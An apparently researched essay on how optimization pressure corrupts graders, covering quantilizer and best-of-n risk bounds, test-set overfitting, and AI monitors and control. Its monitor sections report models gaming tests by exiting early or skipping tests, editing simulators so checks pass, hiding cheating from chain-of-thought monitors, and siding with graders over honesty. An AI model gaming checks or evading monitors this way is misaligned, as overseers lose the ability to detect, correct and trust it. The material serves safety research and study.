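A *quantilizer* ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The trusted distribution might be the actions a person would take or, for an LLM, the outputs of a starting model that the developers have already tested. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

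Let *D*(a) be the probability of output *a* under the trusted distribution, and let *c*(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1. The scaling factor is 1/q, so the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a* satisfies *Q*(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all outputs gives

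Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds for any grader, even one that gives the top score to every harmful output.

Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of limit, with n in place of 1/q. An output *a* can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which has probability at most nD(a). Beirami and colleagues show that if all outputs have different scores, *a* wins with probability exactly Fⁿ − (F − D(a))ⁿ, where *F* is the share of outputs that score no higher than *a*. For a rare output with the top score, this is very close to nD(a).

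Suppose one summary in 100,000 from the news site's starting model falsely accuses someone of a crime.

| Selection | Most that the risk can grow | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top 10% | 10 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| Random pick from the top 1%, or best of 100 | 100 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| Random pick from the top 0.1%, or best of 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| Best of 100,000 | 100,000 times | none |

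Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that the risk can grow this fast. They study programs that draw N outputs, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and keep the one with the highest proxy score. In their simplest example, an unsafe output has probability *ε* on each draw, passes the safety model and outscores the only alternative, so the program selects it whenever it is drawn at least once. If *ε* is 1 in 100,000, the chance of selecting the unsafe output is about 1% with 1,000 draws and 63% with 100,000. The safety model's root-mean-square error in this example is at most √*ε*, or about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little warning.

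For the same limit on harm, a quantilizer gets a higher average proxy score than best-of-n. A random pick from the top 1% beats 99.5% of the starting model's outputs on average, while the best of 100 beats about 99.0%. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher average proxy score under the same guarantee. To limit every possible harm to 1/q times its original level, a method has to cap the probability of each output a at D(a)/q, where D(a) is its probability under the starting model. The average score is then highest if the method gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows, working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1.

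A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 outputs, scoring them all and picking one at random from the best 100. It picks each draw with probability at most 1/100, so the risk grows by a factor of at most 10,000/100 = 100. This limit is the same as for best-of-100, even though the grader scores 10,000 outputs. The limit depends on the fraction of draws the program can pick from, so the number of queries alone doesn't determine it.

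*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of the true score and the proxy score. If the grader never underrates an output, and overrates outputs from the trusted distribution by *k* on average, the quantilizer's average true score is at least its average proxy score minus *k/q*. The news site's judge overrates 1% of summaries by six marks, so *k* is 0.06.

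| Random pick from | Judge's mark | Editor's mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 7.03 | 6.97 | 0.06 |
| Top 20% | 9.05 | 8.75 | 0.30 |
| Top 10% | 9.10 | 8.50 | 0.60 |
| Top 2% | 9.50 | 6.50 | 3.00 |
| Top 1% | 10.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The gap equals k/q in every row because the judge's errors are all at the very top of its ranking, which is the worst place for them. A random pick from the top 20% still gives the site better summaries than best-of-n does at its peak, which was 8.44 with eight draws.

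Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks, each with recordings of human play and a flawed proxy score. In all three, an agent trained by reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and did worse than the quantilizers. Plain imitation of the recordings was harder to beat. The clearest success was a 1% quantilizer for a simulated hopping robot, whose proxy score rewarded leaning forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee didn't cover the remaining tasks because their proxies could underrate an action as well as overrate it.

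### Leaving the trusted distribution

The guarantee depends entirely on the trusted distribution. Carey's paper states that if a method gives any probability to an output that the trusted distribution never produces, the possible harm has no limit. An LLM optimizer is likely to come close to this case, because a rewritten prompt can make a model produce text that it almost never produced before.

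A limit on KL divergence doesn't restore the guarantee. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence was only 0.15 nats, but some answers had become ten million times as likely. A quantilizer caps how many times as likely any output can become, whereas KL divergence only averages the logarithm of that ratio.

Wachi and colleagues prove an intermediate result that applies to any selection method. It limits how much selection can change the unsafe share of the outputs that pass the safety model. If that share was originally *κ*, it changes by at most √((*C* − 1)*κ*(1 − *κ*)). Here *C* is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its original one, with both probabilities and the average taken over passing outputs and the average weighted by the new probabilities. If *κ* is 1 in 100,000 and *C* is 100, the unsafe share can reach about 3%. If no single output's ratio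 exceeds 100, the share can reach only 0.1%.

Repeated selection makes the limits much looser. In the search that Brandenberger and colleagues model, each round edits the current candidate twice and keeps the better edit. This can at most double the probability of any particular edit. The next round starts from the winner, so these factors multiply, and after *T* rounds a given sequence of edits can be up to 2^T times as likely as without selection. Suppose a chain of unselected edits ends in a harmful output one time in 100,000. With selection, the limit on the risk exceeds 100% after 17 rounds, or 34 proposals. For 34 independent draws from a model with the same base risk, the limit would be 34 in 100,000.

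The real risk after 17 rounds might still be tiny, but the theory no longer guarantees that. Even this calculation assumes that the proposer doesn't see the scores. In OPRO and GEPA the proposer does see them, so its proposals depend on the grader's mistakes, and a test of unselected edits can't show how often it will propose something harmful. MIRI's summary mentions a related weakness in ordinary quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

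### Test sets that wear out

Even a perfect judge can mislead a search, because each score is an average over a limited number of tasks, and a prompt may score well by suiting those particular tasks. Giummarra and colleagues' formula for the gain expected from luck covers a simple version of this problem. The theory of *adaptive data analysis* covers the harder version, in which each candidate prompt depends on earlier scores.

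Suppose a developer fixes *k* candidates before seeing any scores, and tests each on the same *n* tasks with scores between 0 and 1. A standard inequality then gives 95% confidence that every candidate's measured average is within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of its average over all possible tasks. For 1,000 candidates and 4,000 tasks, this margin is 3.6 percentage points.

This no longer holds once candidates depend on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition, where entrants submit lists of yes-or-no answers and see how many are right. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions,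 the final list should score about 61% on the leaderboard. With 300 questions, about the size of GEPA's larger validation sets, 100 submissions are enough for about 63%. Both lists would be right half the time on fresh questions.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that an LLM optimizer can overfit like this without being asked to cheat. Frontier LLMs searching for better programs fitted them to the specific configurations in a benchmark.

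#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to make a test set last longer. The developer splits the tasks into a training set, which the search can use freely, and a *holdout*, which only the algorithm can see. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

1. It compares the candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout.
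2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The search then learns almost nothing about the holdout except that the two agree.
3. If they differ by more, the candidate has probably overfitted. The algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget *B*.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

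The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size. But the constants in the theorem are large. For 1,000 candidates and a budget of ten that overfit, keeping errors below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 17 million holdout tasks. The algorithm may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

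#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is simpler because it is only meant to keep the best score accurate. It shows a new score only if that score beats the previous best by at least a margin *η*. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

The proof relies on there being relatively few possible sequences of replies. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and every improvement is at least η, so there can be only about 1/η improvements, however many candidates the search submits. All other replies repeat an old score. There are therefore relatively few candidates that the search could ever submit, and the standard inequality can cover all of them at once. With the best choice of η, the error is at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard.

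The table gives the Ladder theorem's upper bound on error at 95% confidence, in percentage points, with η chosen to minimize that bound.

| Test tasks | 1,000 submissions | 1,000,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 54 | 65 |
| 4,000 | 22 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 9 |

Making a thousand times as many submissions barely changes the error. The size of the test set matters much more, and with 300 tasks the guarantee is useless. Many real test sets are even smaller. All but one of Wahi's suites had only four to eight held-out cases (the other had 19), so one case in those smaller suites could change the result by 12 to 25 points.

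The Ladder did much better in practice than its theorem guarantees. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's score stayed within the error expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, though little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

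Parallel searches weaken the Ladder's protection if each search has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that an entrant with *M* accounts can make the number of test tasks needed grow in proportion to *M*. Ten searches that share what they learn may therefore need a test set ten times as large.

Some evidence suggests that the Ladder suits LLMs. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), LLM agents developed machine learning models and learned only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far. They performed as well, or nearly as well, as agents that saw the numerical scores. The gap between performance on validation data and on fresh data was small for all eight datasets. The agents did overfit when they had direct access to the validation data and were pushed to exploit it. A model that memorized the test data in its original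 training could also get around the Ladder, because it wouldn't depend on the feedback.

#### A grader that is wrong on every task

These methods control *sampling error*, the difference between the average on the test tasks and the average on all possible tasks. Like Wahi's held-out contract cases, they can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes on every task.

If the news site's prompt search finds the closing sentence that earns an undeserved ten, training and held-out summaries will both score ten. Thresholdout then returns the training score without using any of its budget, and the Ladder shows a large improvement. Both results are statistically correct, because the judge would give nearly every new summary a ten.

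### How much a proxy has to convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers must provide about what they want before a very capable system can safely maximize a proxy. In their model, the system knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the system brings it about.

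The system is compared with two reference points. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve when it contains no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the average true reward when a capable system maximizes a reward function that has nothing to do with those wishes. A highly capable robot might rearrange the world in an arbitrary way. A result is catastrophic if its average true reward is below a threshold V†. This threshold lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.

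Their first theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

I ≥ (1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))], with b = V̄ + σ̄/2.

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. In the formula, *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The theorem has three conditions:

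- The system's average true reward is at least V†.
- The true reward function is independent of which outcome distributions the environment makes possible.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

The model also assumes that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, that V̄ isn't negative, and that the designers fix the proxy beforehand, knowing nothing about the actual environment except what the true reward function reveals.

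With V† = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

A simplified case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. If all outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups and the environment makes only one group possible, p is 1/1,000. The designers don't know which group it will be, so the outcome the proxy scores highest in each group must be reasonably safe. Each of the 1,000 groups requires its own information, because rewards in one group can't be used to predict rewards in another.

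Real preferences are less arbitrary, since similar outcomes usually have similar value. Marklund and colleagues' second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell share one true reward, which is independent of the rewards of other cells. The formula stays the same except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for the detailed state of a large software system over several years. It is less plausible for a broad cell such as "the program passes its tests", which a capable system can reach in most environments.

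#### Do the conditions fit a judge of short outputs?

The theorem is almost uninformative about a judge that scores short texts. A developer can make a model write any given text, so if the text itself is the outcome, *p* is 1 and the large multiplier disappears.

The safety threshold also cannot exist unless all texts are equally good. If every text is available and true rewards are independent draws, a text chosen blindly is as good on average as one chosen by a meaningless reward function. V₀ then equals V̄, so no threshold can lie between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. The third condition is also unrealistic here, because two summaries that differ by a comma are nearly always about equally good.

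The outcome could instead be what happens after someone acts on the text. Many such outcomes would be hard to attain, but the judge scores the text without seeing them. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that evaluate actions directly *deontological*, and their theorems don't cover them. The theory fits better when an agent's score depends on results over a long period. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

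#### A moderate amount of optimization

The third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It considers a system that maximizes *λ* times the proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a safe starting distribution, rather than the proxy reward alone. *λ* represents optimization pressure. The starting distribution gives equal probability to each of the best policies available without any information.

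The theorem applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. For any limit on information, however small, there is then a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero that together give a better result than V₀.

For the proof, Marklund and colleagues choose a convenient proxy, a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise, and show that the average true reward rises as λ increases from zero. Their calculation also shows that, for any other proxy, the initial slope is the average covariance between the proxy and the true reward across the starting distribution. A little optimization therefore helps if the covariance is positive, meaning that outputs with higher proxy scores tend to be better, but optimization does harm from the start if it is negative.

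The news site's judge illustrates this, with the starting model as the safe distribution. The system multiplies the probability of each summary by e^(λm), where *m* is the judge's mark, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The editor's average mark is 6.97 at λ = 0, peaks at about 8.1 near λ = 1.1, falls to 5.3 at λ = 4, and approaches 4 as λ grows further. The theorem guarantees that a good λ exists for some proxy, but it doesn't give the value of λ or guarantee that one exists for a particular developer's judge.

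### What a developer can estimate today

For best-of-n from a fixed model, a developer can calculate a usable limit. If a better check finds no harmful output in a random sample of *N*, the harm rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The best of n draws is then harmful with probability at most 3n/N, so keeping the risk below *r* means using at most rN/3 draws. With 3,000 checked outputs and a tolerable risk of 1%, that allows ten draws. A developer can't do this calculation for an LLM optimizer without knowing how often it will make harmful proposals after reading the grader's scores. The developer can test the final prompt's outputs only after the search is over.

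A developer using a holdout or a Ladder knows the number of tasks and submissions and can calculate the possible sampling error. But calculating the grader's average error on the optimized outputs would require true scores for outputs that don't exist yet.

Marklund and colleagues' formula requires knowing how attainable outcomes are and how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. Nobody knows how to measure either for an LLM judge. The length of a scoring guide limits how much information the guide itself can add, but much of the judge's standard comes from its training.

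The initial slope in Goldilocks' Law is easier to estimate. A few hundred ordinary outputs with both scores will usually show whether a little optimization helps. They won't reliably show where to stop, because that depends on rare outputs with undeserved high scores. A sample of 200 summaries from the news site has a 13% chance of containing none of the undeserved tens. The judge would then seem to agree perfectly with the editor, and the calculation would put no limit on optimization.

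## What follows for monitors that watch for misconduct?

A monitor is also a grader, so training or selecting a system on a monitor's verdicts can produce a system that exploits the monitor's errors. Much of the research on monitors belongs to *AI control*, the study of safety measures meant to work even if the watched model is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. These measures include monitoring the model, limiting what it can access, and requiring human approval for risky actions.

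### How a monitor differs from a judge

Misconduct is usually rare, so most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 1,000 actions, and its monitor catches 83% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over 100,000 actions, the monitor flags 83 bad ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 13 is real. A stricter filter leaves people fewer alarms to read but also removes real ones. Anthropic uses a second filtering stage when it monitors its own staff's use of its models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's figures, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the real ones.

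A single miss by a monitor can also matter much more than a single error by a judge. A news site can tolerate one overrated summary in a hundred, but not one missed command that deletes its archive. Suppose a misaligned model makes 20 attempts at something harmful, and the monitor catches each with 95% probability. The chance of catching all 20 is 36%, so the monitor is a poor barrier against irreversible harm. But it is almost certain to catch at least one, which makes it a good way to discover that the model is misaligned. Both conclusions assume that the misses are independent. If the monitor always misses one kind of misconduct, it will never catch a model that does only that.

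Finally, the monitored model may itself optimize against the monitor. It may have learned that a monitor is reading its work, and training may have taught it what graders penalize. Models that adapt to a monitor's replies can defeat it. In a 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of training was not robust to repeated adversarial attempts.

### How optimization pressure reaches a monitor

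The most direct way to optimize against a monitor is to make its verdict part of the training reward. Developers can also expose a model's reasoning to the reward by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the models' reasoning.

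Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the error. With 8% of episodes affected, a sample of that size has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

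Developers also put optimization pressure on a monitor when they use it to choose among *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training. Suppose they test 20 checkpoints in 1,000 sessions each and release the one with the fewest alarms. If all 20 are equally bad and each session has a 1% chance of an alarm, a checkpoint triggers ten alarms on average, but the one they release triggers an average of only 4.6, less than half as many, purely by luck.

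Fresh test sessions would expose a checkpoint that triggered few alarms by luck, but not one whose misconduct falls in the monitor's blind spot. If each of 20 checkpoints has a 1% chance of being like this, and such a checkpoint always triggers the fewest alarms, developers who release the checkpoint with the fewest alarms have about an 18% chance of releasing one with hidden misconduct. That assumes the checkpoints are independent, but the chance can't exceed 20% even if they aren't. Choosing among 20 checkpoints is a modest amount of selection, 2.05 nats by the usual best-of-n formula, but the 1% would be higher if earlier training had already favoured hidden misconduct.

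A similar kind of selection happens when developers keep changing a system's training data or instructions until the alarms stop. Trying ten fixes is like choosing among ten checkpoints, except that the developers design each fix knowing how the previous ones did. Anthropic warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation can have an effect similar to training on it.

Letting an agent retry after a block adds optimization pressure on the monitor during deployment. For example, a monitor might flag 95% of cheating solutions and no honest ones, while the agent starts afresh after each rejection until a solution passes.

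| Share of attempts that cheat | Average attempts needed | Share of accepted solutions that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 16.8 | 83% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row of the table. Retries are dangerous when honest solutions are rare, because then most of what eventually passes is cheating that the monitor missed. Lyu and colleagues' models likewise exploited their judges mainly on hard problems, where honest answers seldom succeeded. If the agent also learns from the monitor's reasons, the results could be worse than those in the table.

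### Accuracy without pressure

Monitors can be very accurate when nobody selects on their verdicts. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 programming-contest problems in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the tests. LLM judges then acted as monitors, reading each problem and the finished program to decide whether the agent had cheated.

Human reviewers confirmed 12 cases of cheating in 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 caught ten of the 12 and wrongly flagged three other submissions, or about 1%. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 caught every case and raised one false alarm, while the older GPT-4.1 made no mistakes.

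Twelve cases are too few to establish a miss rate, since two misses are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 48%. The reviewers also didn't examine most of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so they may have overlooked some cheating. Gabor and colleagues expect larger codebases to be harder to judge, and cite another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, on which LLM judges did substantially worse with real software projects than with contest problems. The agents had not been trained against these judges, so the results don't show how the judges would perform against agents that had been.

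### OpenAI's study of chain-of-thought monitors

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested monitors at OpenAI with and without optimization pressure. At first they only observed, using the weaker GPT-4o to check a frontier reasoning model's work for cheating as it trained on coding tasks.

The reasoning model had discovered two exploits that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both left recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple search and calculate the monitor's *recall*, the share of cases it had caught.

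| What the monitor read | Recall: early exit | Recall: skipped tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Chain of thought as well | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The chain of thought helped so much because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. The monitor also caught subtler exploits that worked only on particular tasks, but nobody knows how many of those it missed.

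OpenAI used the monitor's alarms to find and fix flaws in the training tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that even this applies slight optimization pressure against the monitor, because developers fix only the flaws it reveals, and exploits it misses continue to earn reward. They had seen no evidence of this effect.

In a second experiment, they trained a less capable model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. A baseline agent earned its reward by passing the tests, while another agent also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

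The agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero for this agent, while the same monitor's recall rose to nearly 100% for the baseline. Open cheating no longer earned a reward, so training reinforced only the cheating that the agent's reasoning didn't reveal. This behaviour was hidden in the model's weights, whereas a person can read the exploits in GEPA's prompts.

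In Baker and colleagues' experiment, training against the monitor helped at first and did harm later. Both agents could retry each task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated no more. From about a quarter of the way through, the rate at which its cheating got past the monitor rose quickly, while the baseline's stayed low. Stopping early would have kept the benefit, but the researchers knew when to stop only because they could measure cheating without the monitor. Leaving the monitor out of training also had a drawback, because halfway through, the baseline agent often used all 32 attempts without producing a solution the monitor accepted.

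The experiment may exaggerate how easily training defeats a monitor. Baker and colleagues hid the agent's actions from the monitor to study the chain of thought alone. In a comment cited by the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy argues that this made concealment the easiest option, because the agent had to hide only its intentions while the monitor could not see its edits to the tests. The exploits were also simple enough to carry out without much written reasoning, and more complex ones may be harder to hide.

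### Later experiments

Several later experiments, which the same essay summarizes, suggest that training against a detector sometimes produces honesty instead of concealment. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, the research organization FAR used reinforcement learning to train models against lie detectors that read their internal activations. The models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. They lied less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%, or when the KL penalty was strong. In FAR's *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models trained on coding tasks learned to hide their cheating in some settings, but became honest when both the KL penalty and the penalty for triggering the detector were high enough.

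These results are more favourable to KL penalties than those of Gao and colleagues, who found the penalties no better than stopping training early. The results may differ because FAR's penalty kept the models close to a starting model that was already honest. FAR's results also show that a moderate difference in recall can matter a lot, although the 70% and 80% thresholds come from one dataset and may not apply elsewhere.

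In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues try to predict when training will make reasoning harder to monitor by comparing what the reward encourages in the output with what it encourages in the chain of thought. The two were in conflict in Baker and colleagues' experiment, because the tests rewarded cheating while the monitor penalized reasoning about it. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards reduce monitorability and that models struggle to optimize them. Their theory predicts that rewarding something unrelated to the task's outcome, which might include writing legibly, does not reduce monitorability.

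### Models that side with their grader

A monitor can also lose its value if other training has taught the model to work out what graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and counts a monitor in deployment as a grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

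The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore gave models false beliefs that put the grader and OpenAI's leadership in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing tasks while the company's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Any difference in the copies' behaviour then shows whether the grader or the leadership influences the model more. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might recognize the test and do what it thinks the testers want.

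They applied this method to two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

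The grader's supposed preference shifted the model's behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points later. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the grader on neutral matters, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little. Training on cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to follow the grader. An open model that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour by 86 points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 points for the original model.

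The trend in o3 varied between evaluations, and the released model also had safety training, which these checkpoints lacked. None of the experiments placed a monitor over a deployed agent. But if the finding carries over to deployment, a clean monitoring record may show only that the model behaves well where it expects a monitor to flag misconduct. Højmark and colleagues also warn that penalizing a reward-seeker's misconduct may teach it what graders check without changing its goal.

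Reading the chain of thought won't always reveal reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a tool that reads internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

### How much assurance monitoring provides

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's current models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It argues that the models are probably not very good at acting covertly, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that is already known or arises only in particular contexts. For unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, it calls successful mitigation only "somewhat likely". Anthropic now rates the overall risk as low instead of very low, because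 incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

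The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither. If METR is right, monitoring currently provides only a small part of the assurance, and most of the rest will disappear as models become more capable.

Monitoring can fail even without optimization pressure. Mowshowitz points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only during a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

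### Whether to train against monitors

People who want to keep monitors out of training argue that training against a monitor destroys the evidence developers need most. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, and never on its reasoning or the tools developers use to interpret the model. Baker and colleagues recommend accepting a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable or more expensive model, to keep the chain of thought informative.

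Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, stresses that developers need a detector they haven't trained against. If they train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still check its internals. Training on the internals might leave no reliable check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it causes concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

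Schoen was responding to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who had argued that all training uses imperfect proxies for good behaviour, and that nobody yet knows the facts that determine which proxies are safe. Nanda thinks some goals may be easier to specify from a model's internals, such as the goal that a model shouldn't behave well merely because someone is watching. He added in his reply to Schoen that training that defeats one detector doesn't necessarily defeat all the others. He expects that developers who train against a fixed detector could usually build a new one afterwards. He worries more about updating the detector throughout training, because that could teach the model to resist detectors in general.

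Matt MacDermott distinguishes training against a detector from using it to choose among finished models. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a developer who tries methods until one passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model. If the developer trains directly on the test and models can easily learn to pass it, they all pass and the chance stays at 10%. The example assumes that passing the test is easier to learn than becoming aligned. FAR's experiments suggest that whether this is true depends on the detector.

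The acceptable amount of pressure also depends on the kind of misconduct. If training removes most careless work but hides the rest, users may still be better off. But a monitor is supposed to find hidden scheming, in which a model deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore favours training against some proxies for carelessness and reward hacking while keeping others for evaluation. For scheming, it says that developers should probably not deploy a model they catch. The two problems are hard to separate in practice, because a model that learns to leave ordinary cheating out of its reasoning might also leave out more serious plans.

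Anthropic's stated policy is to keep its main monitors out of training. When a monitor reveals a problem, developers build a separate test that recreates it, use that test to compare possible fixes, and train on a third set of data. The monitors' findings still influence training indirectly, and Mowshowitz argues that using monitors as anything except an emergency alarm will favour concealment. A few dozen decisions about fixes apply far less pressure than thousands of rewards, but their effects could build up over several generations of models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

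## Which measures let a grader withstand more optimization?

Developers can protect a grader by improving it, limiting the search, or letting the grader make fewer decisions. The best choice depends on the kind of error. Averaging reduces random errors, which vary from one grader or task to the next, but it often leaves systematic errors, which recur with the same kind of output. Faults in the harness have to be fixed in its code, because even a perfect judge can't correct a score that the harness records wrongly.

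### Ensembles

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several graders, so fooling one of them is no longer enough. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" model labelled the comparisons and supplied the true score. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels.

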